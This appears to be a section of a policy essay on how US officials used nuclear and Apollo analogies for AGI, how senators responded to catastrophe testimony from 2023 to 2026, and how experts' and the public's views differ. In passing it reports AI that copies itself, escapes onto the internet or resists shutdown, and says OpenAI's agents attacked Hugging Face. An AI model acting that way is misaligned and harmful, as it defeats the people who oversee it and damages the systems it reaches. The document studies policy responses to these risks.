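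On 28 February 2025, Chris Wright, Trump's energy secretary, visited Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and declared "We're at the start of a new Manhattan Project", according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025). The radio station WPLN reports that he called it critical for America to win this race, as it had been in the first. Wright's department inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories, including Oak Ridge, and he was also there to promote nuclear energy as a source of power for AI, so he had local reasons to choose this comparison.

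He also seems to believe in it. In a speech to his staff, which the Department of Energy published as *Secretary Chris Wright Delivers Welcome Remarks to DOE Staff*, he credited nuclear weapons with ensuring that America won the war, kept the peace and then won the Cold War. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*, draw the opposite lesson from the same period. America's monopoly lasted only four years, and the arms race that followed brought the country closer to destruction than it had ever been. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even.

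Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025. In the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), he called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He ordered the Energy Department to combine federal supercomputers and scientific data into a platform on which AI would test hypotheses and automate research. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, and 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on one of them.

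Trump's order does not mention AGI and makes the work depend on whatever money Congress provides, so it is not the project that the USCC wanted. Trump wrote that America was in a race for technological dominance, but the omission of AGI makes the order weak evidence of how he had heard the catastrophe warnings.

His officials also compared the mission to the Apollo programme that same day. The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) says Apollo inspired the mission. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, called it the largest marshalling of federal scientific resources since Apollo, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s moonshot*. Officials who compare one programme to both a secret weapons project and a televised voyage are probably using the comparisons mainly to convey its size and urgency.

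### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It is modelled on mutual assured destruction, in which no nuclear power dares to strike first because its victim could still destroy it in return. Dan Hendrycks had organised the 2023 extinction statement, Eric Schmidt's commission had urged America to win the AI competition, and Alexandr Wang had founded the AI company Scale.

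The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* argues that a country that builds superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of the technology, and everyone's if it loses control. Its rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, perhaps with cyberattacks, and a government that expects sabotage may decide not to start. By this reasoning, an American Manhattan Project for AGI would invite attack, and fear of losing control can restrain a race even without a treaty.

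The parallel with nuclear deterrence is weak in one important respect. Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation for a visible attack, whereas a government that sabotages an AI project must act before the danger appears. It would have to judge how close its rival was to superintelligence, and could mistake an ordinary commercial model for a bid for dominance or miss an algorithmic breakthrough that required no new data centre. Mueller, in the RAND and Perry World House papers, treated an attack on AI facilities as one of the dangers of the race. Katzke and Futerman fear that China might go beyond cyberattacks to a limited conventional strike, or even a small nuclear one.

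*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answered critics by restating that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. If this is right, superpowers will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and the useful task is to make those threats less likely to end in war.

Nuclear history only partly supports that forecast. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but let China test a bomb in 1964, as they had let the Soviet Union do in 1949. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and a cyberattack widely attributed to the United States and Israel later damaged Iran's uranium enrichment equipment. Countries have sabotaged weaker states' nuclear programmes, but the superpowers tolerated each other's. Hendrycks and his colleagues could reply that superintelligence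 would threaten a rival more than a first atomic bomb did.

### Apollo, or no race at all

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, propose Apollo as a better model. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat at RAND, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. Both programmes cost about 0.4% of America's yearly output, equivalent to $100 billion a year today, they write, but the Manhattan Project was a secret military effort to build one weapon, while Apollo was public and civilian and produced technology with many uses. They expect AGI to be useful across the economy, so they think the country that applies it best will gain more than the one that invents it first.

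They also think secrecy would lose the public's trust. Nuclear power has, by their count, caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, yet its association with the bomb and people's fear of radiation slowed its spread. A secret AGI project could provoke similar suspicion, as well as a militarised race with China, which is good at building the power stations and other infrastructure that AI needs. They would rather present AGI as a peaceful scientific project, while funding research on safety and security and using diplomacy to avoid escalation.

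Comparing AGI to Apollo instead of the Manhattan Project does not remove the rivalry. Chessen and Martell still call American leadership in AGI vital. Apollo was also a race against the Soviet Union, and the joint moon expedition Kennedy proposed in 1963 never took place. Chessen and Martell worry about accidents largely because they would damage trust, but an open programme could lose control of a superintelligence as easily as a secret one.

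In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024), Max Tegmark, a physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, opposes a race to AGI under any name. He argues that a machine better than people at all thinking would also be better at AI research, so it could improve itself faster than anyone could learn to control it. Because competition would leave no time to solve that problem, he calls the race a "suicide race" and considers AGI a threat to national security. He wants America to build powerful AI tools for science, health care and defence instead.

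Tegmark weakened his case by overstating it. He accused the USCC of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that AGI was almost certainly controllable, but its recommendation doesn't mention control. He could fairly have criticized that omission without alleging fraud. He also called loss of control almost inevitable and said that leading experts agreed nobody knew how to prevent it. The 2024 survey of AI researchers that Alexander cites shows widespread worry, but not agreement that catastrophe is nearly certain.

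Katzke and Futerman want America and China to verify that neither is building superintelligence, perhaps with help from an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. They think intelligence agencies could spot such a project from its energy use, data centres and researchers' movements. That may be harder than they suggest, since companies already build enormous data centres for ordinary business.

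A superintelligence treaty would avoid part of what defeated the Baruch Plan, because neither side would have to destroy a weapon it already had. But the side that is behind may suspect that a halt would preserve the other's lead. China has already made a similar complaint about American export controls.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The designers of the atomic bomb understood its physics far better than anyone understands AGI. In 1940 two physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, estimated how much uranium a bomb would need. Their figure was too low, but the calculation showed that a bomb was practical. By 1945 the scientists at Los Alamos trusted the simpler of their two designs enough to let the air force drop it on Hiroshima without a full test. Nobody can make a similar calculation for AGI, so a government that copied the Manhattan Project could not be sure that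 its method would work or that it had reached its goal.

Manhattan Project scientists could calculate whether their experiment might end the world. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others did the calculations and concluded that this was practically impossible. No one has a comparable way to calculate whether people will lose control of AGI.

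Another difference is who pays for the work and controls it. In 1942 only governments would have paid for a bomb, and the American government owned what the project produced. Katzke and Futerman put the project's cost at around $30 billion in today's money. Their figure is much lower than Chessen and Martell's because it adjusts only for inflation, not economic growth. By either measure, the largest technology companies spent far more in 2025 alone. A Manhattan Project for AGI would therefore add government priority, secrecy and control more than money. Someone who fears companies' haste might welcome government control, though a government rushing to beat China might be no more careful.

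Unlike a bomb, a superintelligence could act on its own, as Katzke and Futerman point out, and this difference matters most for the warnings. They add that the more military power a superintelligence would give its owner, the more dangerous it would be if the owner lost control of it. People who lived under the nuclear threat mainly feared an enemy's weapons, so it made sense to ask whose side had them. Kuiken's answer to Axios would have been a good one about a bomb, but it does not fit a superintelligence as well.

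The nearest nuclear equivalent to losing control of AGI is an accident. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. Owning more missiles than the Americans would not have protected the Soviet Union from a mistake in its own system. Speakers who want to convey the danger of losing control would do better to cite this incident than the race to build the bomb.

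### Does the comparison make people want to race?

Much of the evidence suggests that these speakers wanted to race before they made nuclear comparisons. In 2021, Schmidt's commission called for victory over China without making AGI central to its case. Kuiken warned his colleagues that China might surprise them, and he cited both Apollo and the Manhattan Project as examples of how government can hire industry. Chessen and Martell rejected the Manhattan Project comparison but still wanted America to lead. Hendrycks used a nuclear comparison to argue for deterrence.

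A comparison can still shape how a government pursues what it already wants. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong drew on official records and interviews to argue that historical comparisons helped shape American leaders' decisions about the Vietnam War, and were not just used to justify them afterwards. The memory of Korea, where China had entered the war, helped persuade officials to escalate gradually instead of attacking North Vietnam with greater force at once. Similarly, officials who think of AGI as a second Manhattan Project may be more willing to accept secrecy and military control, even if the comparison isn't why they want to win.

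The Manhattan Project comparison may also affect people in other countries. China Daily (2024), a state-owned newspaper, reported that the USCC had proposed a "Manhattan Project-like" AI initiative to compete with China. One article doesn't show what Chinese leaders concluded, but the USCC's account of events in 2017 suggests that they notice American achievements in AI. That May, a program made by Google's DeepMind beat China's best Go player, and Chinese commentators called it a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that had alarmed Americans in 1957. Two months later, the Chinese government published its plan to lead the world in AI.

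## How US legislators responded to testimony about catastrophe

Members of Congress also often compare AI to nuclear technology, but senators sometimes mean power plants rather than bombs. In May 2023 Lindsey Graham, a Republican, told a Senate hearing that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from a federal commission, and he wanted AI companies to need a licence too. This kind of comparison supports creating an ordinary domestic regulator and has little to do with beating an enemy.

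Legislators answer to voters who fear AI, and they also oversee the armed forces and intelligence agencies, so they have reason to pay attention to both the danger of AGI and the rivalry with other countries over it. They question witnesses on the record, so anyone can check which part of a warning each legislator took up, though legislators may say something different in private.

### Extinction heard as unemployment

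On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard testimony from Sam Altman of OpenAI, IBM's chief privacy officer Christina Montgomery, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry. The official transcript is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat chairing the hearing, read out Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. Altman did not correct him, but talked about employment and predicted that future jobs would be better.

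Marcus then told the senators that he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never said what was. Given another chance, Altman said that he feared the industry would cause significant harm to the world, and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", but he still did not mention extinction.

Yudkowsky and Soares complain that Altman played the danger down before Congress, and this exchange supports them. But he was more forthcoming later in the hearing. He proposed testing whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and said the ability to help create new biological agents might be a good threshold for requiring a licence. He told Mazie Hirono, a Democrat, that existing models didn't need a licensing agency but AGI would. A senator who already knew the subject could have recognised the risk of losing control of AI in these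 answers, but they probably sounded like technical details to anyone else.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the bluntest question about extinction. He told the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that they might regulate it badly anyway, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use it, on purpose or by accident, to kill everyone. He then asked what two or three rules they would make. Montgomery wanted companies to disclose how they trained their models and how well the models performed. Marcus wanted a safety review before any mass release, an agency to monitor products afterwards, and money for safety research. Altman proposed a licensing agency, safety tests and independent audits. In Kennedy's scenario, people controlled the AI that did the killing, so it was closer to misuse than to loss of control.

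The other senators asked mostly about elections, children, privacy, copyright and local news. Towards the end, Marcus remarked that "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk". A few minutes later, Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, read out a list of AI's potential harms, which covered lost jobs, invaded privacy, the manipulation of people's behaviour and opinions, and damage to free elections.

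### Why senators wanted an agency

Several senators liked the idea of a new agency. Graham wanted one that could take away a company's licence, and Peter Welch, a Democrat, said Congress "absolutely" had to have one. Altman and Marcus agreed. Montgomery preferred to regulate particular uses of AI through existing bodies.

The senators' enthusiasm for a licensing agency came largely from regret about social media. Dick Durbin, the Democrat who chaired the full committee, said that Congress had given online platforms breathing space when they were new and that he was unhappy with the result. Welch had introduced a bill for a digital commission the year before, and thought disinformation was in many ways the biggest threat. Only Hirono discussed licensing in connection with AGI, and she agreed with Altman that AGI could do major harm. Support for the agency is therefore weak evidence that senators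 feared a catastrophe. The Engagious focus groups similarly supported safety policies whether or not they worried about one.

Hawley doubted that an agency would work, because regulators usually end up serving the companies they are meant to watch. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked. The threat of a $100 billion lawsuit might well make a company more careful about fraud or bad medical advice, but it would do less to prevent extinction, because no one would survive to sue. Blumenthal, a former prosecutor, worried instead that companies would "run circles around" an agency that lacked money and scientists.

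Nobody at the hearing pressed for a halt. Marcus had signed the March letter calling for a six-month moratorium, but he told Hawley that he mainly wanted to delay releases to very large numbers of people until someone had reviewed their safety. Cory Booker, a Democrat, said that nobody would pause because no one could enforce a pause. Blumenthal wanted to regulate AI but argued against stopping it, warning that adversaries were moving ahead and that the world would not wait. He also said that classified briefings on AI had "abounded" in the Armed Services Committee, but he put off discussing national security until another day.

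### What changed by July

The same subcommittee met again on 25 July, after the extinction statement. Its witnesses were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Yoshua Bengio, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. All three had signed the statement. In the second transcript, also published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Blumenthal no longer took talk of extinction to be about jobs. He said that people in Connecticut and around the country kept calling AI "scary", and that the image of a machine out of control held their attention. He wanted a new agency to fund research on countermeasures, for instance against an AI that resisted being turned off.

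Blumenthal said that the witnesses' written testimony had reinforced these fears. His constituents and the extinction statement may also have influenced him, and the transcript doesn't show how much each influence mattered. It does show that a legislator's understanding of the warning could change considerably within ten weeks.

The three witnesses stressed different dangers. Amodei divided AI's risks into short-, medium- and long-term, and spent most of his opening remarks on a medium-term one, biological weapons. Some steps in making them require expertise that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for six months and found that AI could already supply some of this expertise, though unreliably. Amodei expected that within two to three years AI might supply all of it.

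Bengio and Russell spent more time on loss of control. Bengio thought human-level AI could be a few years or a few decades away. He estimated that good regulation could make a "rogue AI" perhaps 100 times less likely. But it would not stop people who ignored the rules, so he said governments also needed to develop defences. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023) reproduces Russell's written testimony, in which he asked how people can keep power "forever" over entities more powerful than themselves. He told the senators that any system that broke into other computers or copied itself should trigger a mandatory kill switch.

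The senators' own questions covered a good deal else:

| Senator | Main subjects of questions, 25 July 2023 |
|---|---|
| Blumenthal (Democrat) | Elections, superhuman AI, foreign competitors, ways to shut AI down, reporting of accidents, openly released models |
| Hawley (Republican) | Google's stake in Anthropic, chips and Taiwan, low-paid workers overseas, personal data |
| Klobuchar (Democrat) | Faked election material, scams, researchers' access to data |
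| Blackburn (Republican) | Privacy, musicians' livelihoods |

Almost all the questions about loss of control came from Blumenthal, and even he began with the 2024 election. Observers worried about extinction were still impressed. The Center for AI Policy commended the discussion of existential risk in *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing*, called the amount of attention it received surprising.

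In their press releases, the senators' offices emphasised subjects other than catastrophe. *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, lists his subjects as the role of big technology companies, supply chains, and jobs moving overseas. The first heading in *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders About Principles for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, is election security. Senators' offices write such releases for voters and journalists, so the choice of subjects may reflect what they thought the public cared about. If so, their view of voters' priorities was similar to what later polls found.

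### Chips, China and corporate power

The clearest case of a senator treating a catastrophe warning as a reason to compete with China came in July, and the witness, Amodei, had made part of that argument himself. His first recommendation was to secure the supply of AI chips, so that America could keep its lead and keep the technology away from dangerous people. He argued that this lead would give the country enough "breathing room" to impose strict safety tests on its own companies without falling behind its adversaries.

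Hawley asked about chips but not about tests. He wanted to know where companies made the chips, whether America should ban components from China, and what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to AI production. He concluded that the country urgently needed to separate its supply chains from China's. Amodei replied that he worried more about where American technology ended up than about Chinese parts coming in. But he agreed that production had to move to America faster, because new factories could take five to seven years and he expected some of the worst dangers sooner.

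Hawley also said that the country should have separated its supply chains long ago, so Amodei had given him a new reason for something he already wanted. He feared China less that day than a world in which a few corporations and governments controlled AI, which he called the "true nightmare". He heard danger in the warnings, but he worried much more about who would own AI than about what it might do by itself.

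When Blumenthal asked who America's closest competitors were, Russell put Britain first. He had visited China's main AGI institutions a month earlier and thought people had slightly overstated the threat, since most of the systems he saw were inferior copies of American ones. He said that about 40 of the 50 Chinese start-ups at a prize-giving had state security as their main customer. Bengio wanted to agree on basic safety rules with China and develop defences against rogue AI with allies. Neither man's answer supported a race, but Hawley didn't follow up on them.

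Russell also gave the senators a reason to think of AI as an opportunity. He estimated that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, and described that value as a magnet pulling the world towards it. He later said that AGI start-ups were attracting about $10 billion a month, roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation. He used the comparison to explain why no public agency could match the companies' spending, and why the law should give the companies a strong reason to spend more on safety. Blumenthal later compared the industry to a gold rush without enough police, and said he did not expect it to pause.

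Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page framework for an AI law on 8 September 2023. They proposed an independent body to license the makers of advanced general-purpose models, and included Hawley's proposal to let people sue over harm. They also called for export controls to keep advanced models and chips from China and other rivals. Congress did not turn the framework into law.

### Schumer's closed forums

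Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic leader of the Senate, thought ordinary hearings were too slow for AI. He and three other senators, Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and Democrat Martin Heinrich, organised nine private meetings called AI Insight Forums. The first took place on 13 September. Miller (2023), in *Transcript*, noted that senators had held two public hearings on AI the day before.

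Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other technology leaders attended that first meeting, along with union leaders and critics of the industry. Schumer said afterwards that everyone raised a hand when he asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI, but the question was too broad to commit anyone to a particular law. Hawley refused to attend, objecting that Schumer had invited the biggest monopolists to advise Congress behind closed doors.

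The last two forums took place on 6 December. The first was officially about risk, alignment and "guarding against doomsday scenarios". Bengio and Russell returned, joined by Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, Aleksander Madry of OpenAI and Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded. Unlike the July hearing, this forum included prominent sceptics, such as the AI researcher Andrew Ng and Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

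In his published statement, Bourgon called for domestic regulation, an international coalition, and controls on the hardware used to train AI. Ng wrote afterwards that the discussion had been lively and that he still worried regulators would stifle innovation and open-source software in the name of safety. He was grateful that people in government were paying attention. Both men kept their views, and neither account shows whether any senator changed their mind.

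The other forum that day was about national security. Its guests included Eric Schmidt, whose commission had urged America to win the AI competition, and Alex Karp, head of Palantir, which sells software to the armed forces. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal institute, spoke for civil liberties. Schumer had scheduled discussion of the threat of losing control of AI and the threat from rival countries for the same day, but in separate meetings with largely separate guests. That made it easier for senators to treat the two threats as separate problems, even though each may limit what a government can do about the other.

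Schumer's office published the forums' guest lists and the guests' written statements, but no transcripts. The prepared statements show what witnesses hoped to say, but not which senators attended, what they asked, or whether they found the answers convincing. Participants who later described the meetings had their own causes to promote. The public hearings are therefore much better evidence of how legislators reacted, even though senators may have spoken more freely in the forums.

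### Did danger become funding?

Schumer and his three colleagues published their conclusions on 15 May 2024 as a roadmap for AI policy. Their best-known proposal was for the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence. They did not propose a licensing agency. They asked Senate committees to define AGI better, estimate its likelihood and the size of its risks, and work out a suitable policy.

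After a series of meetings that included a session on doomsday, the senators called for more money for AI. They took the figure from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which had proposed $32 billion a year in 2021, two years before the industry's leaders warned of extinction. Schumer had also announced in June 2023, before the first forum, that innovation would be the guiding aim of his policy. So although the call resembles what Karnofsky feared, that listeners would grasp AI's power and hurry to build it, the warnings may not have prompted it.

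The senators asked for no more than the commission had, and they did not justify the spending mainly by the danger, so fear of catastrophe probably did not produce the proposal. The forums may still have helped an old request gain support by keeping AI in front of senators for months. Some of the money would also have gone to testing AI, including at the government's AI Safety Institute. Marcus, Amodei and Bengio had all asked Congress to fund such work, so part of the proposed spending was a response to danger. The warnings and the wish for more research seem to have been mostly separate influences, with some overlap. Congress never provided the $32 billion.

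That December, a group of senators led by the Republican Mitt Romney combined the two aims more openly when they introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill would have created a federal office to review the most advanced models for their potential to help with biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks. Its main provisions would have let officials stop a dangerous model's release, although someone reading only the title would expect a plan to speed AI up.

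### The China committee in 2025

On 25 June 2025 the House committee on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Members of that committee could be expected to talk about rivalry with China, so any concern about loss of control is more telling than it would be in another committee.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the members that extremely powerful AI might arrive within about two years. He recommended export controls and government testing, much as Amodei had in 2023. Mark Beall, who also testified, thinks officials confuse the race with China and the race to prepare for superintelligence.

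Some members did address the second danger. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until people knew it was safe, and that he was working on a bill about AGI safety. Jill Tokuda, another Democrat, described superintelligence as one of the largest existential threats. Most senators had said nothing so direct in 2023. These two members' views don't necessarily represent the committee's, and neither argued that America should let China lead.

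Less than a week later, on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on most state AI laws, which the House had passed as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. Supporters argued that a patchwork of state rules would help China, but that argument was not enough to keep the ban in the bill. Opponents talked mainly about children, artists and the rights of states, so the vote is weak evidence of senators' views on AGI.

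Hawley's position changed more than most. In May 2023 he preferred lawsuits to an agency and left extinction off his list of harms. In September 2025 he and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, under which the Energy Department would test advanced systems for several dangers, including loss of control, before companies could release them. He still worried about China and corporate power, but he had added a danger that he seemed to overlook two years earlier. This suggests that the dangers a legislator notices in a warning can change over time.

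### Bills in 2026

The L.A. Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread*, published in mid-September 2026, describes two bipartisan efforts to pass a law against AI catastrophe. Senate Republican leader John Thune was working with Democrats on legislation about AI's most catastrophic risks, including its use to develop biological weapons. In the House, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte had introduced a bill that would place independent government auditors inside AI laboratories and give federal officials a kill switch for AI agents in an emergency.

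Thune's talks seem closest to the misuse that Amodei described at a 2023 hearing, while a kill switch for agents is closer to what Russell proposed there. The testimony may not have led to the bill. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only two months earlier, which gave legislators a real example of what Russell had asked them to imagine.

Senator Bernie Sanders went further and proposed a ban. The L.A. Times reported that he and Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, were among the unlikely allies working on legislation to contain AI's greatest dangers. Legislators who want to beat China can vote for testing and auditing because these let companies keep building. A ban would force them to choose between containing AI's dangers and beating China, and Trump had already rejected a ban on superintelligence because he wanted America to lead.

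Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, gave the same reason for opposing a moratorium. "China will overlap us," he said, though he also wanted to make sure models were safe. Blumenthal, a Democrat who wanted strict regulation, had argued against a pause on similar grounds in 2023. Over three years, the proposals for regulating AI became more specific and dealt more directly with catastrophe, but the main objection to stopping hardly changed.

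The L.A. Times said it was far from clear that Johnson would allow a vote on any such bill. Bills not enacted before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then decide what reaches the floor, but will need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

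## Surveys and exercises that compare elites with the public

A senator may vote against a moratorium that a voter tells a pollster she wants. They may disagree, or the difference may arise only because voting on a bill is not the same as answering a poll. Researchers can remove that difference by asking several groups the same questions. Some have done this about AI, though mostly with people who study the technology rather than investors or security officials.

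### AI experts and the public

In 2024 the Pew Research Center asked the American public and AI experts the same questions. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 5,410 adults and 1,013 experts. Pew recruited the adults by randomly sampling home addresses. It found the experts by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences and contacting those who lived in the United States.

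| Answer in 2024 | AI experts | Public | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 76% | 24% | 52 |
| AI will be good for the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% | 39 |
| More excited than concerned | 47% | 11% | 36 |
| Highly concerned about lost jobs | 25% | 56% | 31 |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | 53% | 62% | 9 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to act responsibly | 55% | 59% | 4 |
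| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% | 4 |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% | 0 |

The experts expected much more good from AI than the public did, but wanted regulation about as much. Among the experts, 56% worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much, as did about six in ten members of the public. One expert at a non-profit told Pew that too much regulation would leave the country behind, but that "for us not to have guardrails" was "wild".

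The experts' answers represent only those who replied, because nobody has a reliable count of AI experts that Pew could use to adjust the sample. Among the experts at universities, 60% lacked confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The company employees may know more about their firms' precautions, or may be reluctant to think badly of their own work.

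Pew's questions were also about AI in general. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) covers the dangers in the table and others, including impersonation, misuse of personal data and loss of human connection. It does not cover human extinction or loss of control, so two groups that agree about misinformation could still disagree about AGI.

### Forecasts of benefit and disaster

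The Forecasting Research Institute asks questions closer to the catastrophe warnings. It regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, and puts the same questions to members of the public and to "superforecasters", people with a record of accuracy in geopolitical forecasting. Most superforecasters earned the title in tournaments that ended about a decade ago, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

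The first, second and fourth rows below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey conducted in April and May 2026. The third comes from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey conducted in May and June.

| Forecast in 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share expecting AI to be good for the country over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42% |
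| AI's importance by 2040, on a ten-point scale (average) | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Chance of a major AI disaster by 2050 (median) | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Year AI can do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

On the scale of importance, credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. A major disaster is one in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage.

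The public expected less benefit from AI than experts and superforecasters did, but also thought a disaster less likely. This does not fit the idea that ordinary people hear a danger in the warnings that better-informed people miss. A likelier explanation is that experts and superforecasters think AI will be more powerful, and so expect both more benefit and more risk. Pew's survey has a small example of the same pattern. The public worried more than experts about jobs overall, but only 33% expected AI to leave fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 62% of experts.

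However, a disaster that kills 50 people is far less severe than extinction. The forecasters most often expected such a disaster to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. People who rarely estimate probabilities may also answer such questions differently from experienced forecasters, since the form of the question greatly changes the public's answers about extinction.

The institute published experts' forecasts of a global catastrophe but no figure for the public. It asked how likely AI was, in each of two imagined futures, to kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. If AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2%. If AI could by then match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work, the median forecast was 10%. In that faster future, experts attributed about two-thirds of the total risk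 of such a catastrophe to AI.

Many of these experts must therefore think both that AI will probably be good for the country and that fast progress would carry a serious risk of mass death. An investor could believe both and buy shares without having misunderstood the warnings.

Pew and the institute found gaps of different sizes between experts and the public. Both asked about AI's effect on the country over 20 years, and experts gave almost the same answer in each survey. But only 17% of the public expected a good effect in Pew's survey, a gap of 39 points, compared with 42% in the institute's, a gap of about 16. Growing optimism is unlikely to explain the difference, because Quinnipiac found that people became more pessimistic between 2025 and 2026. The surveys may have offered different answer choices, and people who agree to fill in long forecasting surveys may be unusually interested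 in AI. Pew's random sample is the better guide to what Americans in general think.

The institute also asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system for safety reasons. The median expert and superforecaster gave a 50% chance by 2030, though forecasters could expect such a restriction without wanting one. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This did not count as restricting a first release, because Anthropic had already released both models. The suspension also applied only to foreigners, as one would expect if officials took the warnings to be about rivalry or feared misuse, but not if their main fear was that the models would escape everyone's control.

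Neither organisation reported separate results for investors, legislators or serving security officials. Pew's respondents included some experts who worked in government, but too few to analyse separately.

### How different are elites?

Political scientists have studied gaps between elites and the public on other subjects for decades. In 2022 Joshua Kertzer of Harvard gathered 26 studies in which researchers had run the same randomised experiment on ordinary people and on elites such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) explain his method and test his conclusions in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*.

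Kertzer compared how elites and the public responded to 162 treatments, meaning the messages or facts that researchers had varied at random. For each treatment, he calculated how much each group's answers changed, then subtracted one change from the other. For example, if a warning raised support for regulation by ten points among citizens and by four among officials, the gap would be six points, regardless of how much each group had supported regulation to begin with.

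Kertzer found a statistically significant gap between elites and citizens in 39 of the 162 comparisons (24%). Chance alone would produce about eight. After he corrected for this, 19 remained (12%). He concluded that elites and citizens usually respond to the same information in much the same way.

Guntermann and Lenz, of the University of California, Berkeley, removed 23 comparisons they thought didn't belong, such as placebos and non-political questions, and combined similar ones within each study. The share with a significant gap between elites and the public rose from 12% to 23%, so most comparisons still showed no significant gap. Their main objection was that few of the treatments had an effect. Only 28 significantly changed the public's answers and only 30 the elites'. If a message affects neither group, the two will look alike even if they would respond differently to a message that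 worked.

Where the treatment moved the public, its effect on elites was significantly different in 43% of cases. Where it moved elites, its effect on the public was significantly different in 63%. These percentages rest on very few cases and are probably too high, because selecting cases with large measured effects favors those in which chance inflated one group's response. In about half of all the comparisons, the elite sample had 50 people or fewer, so many real differences could have been missed. Kertzer's finding is a good reason not to assume that officials respond to warnings differently from the public, but it is weak evidence that they respond the same way.

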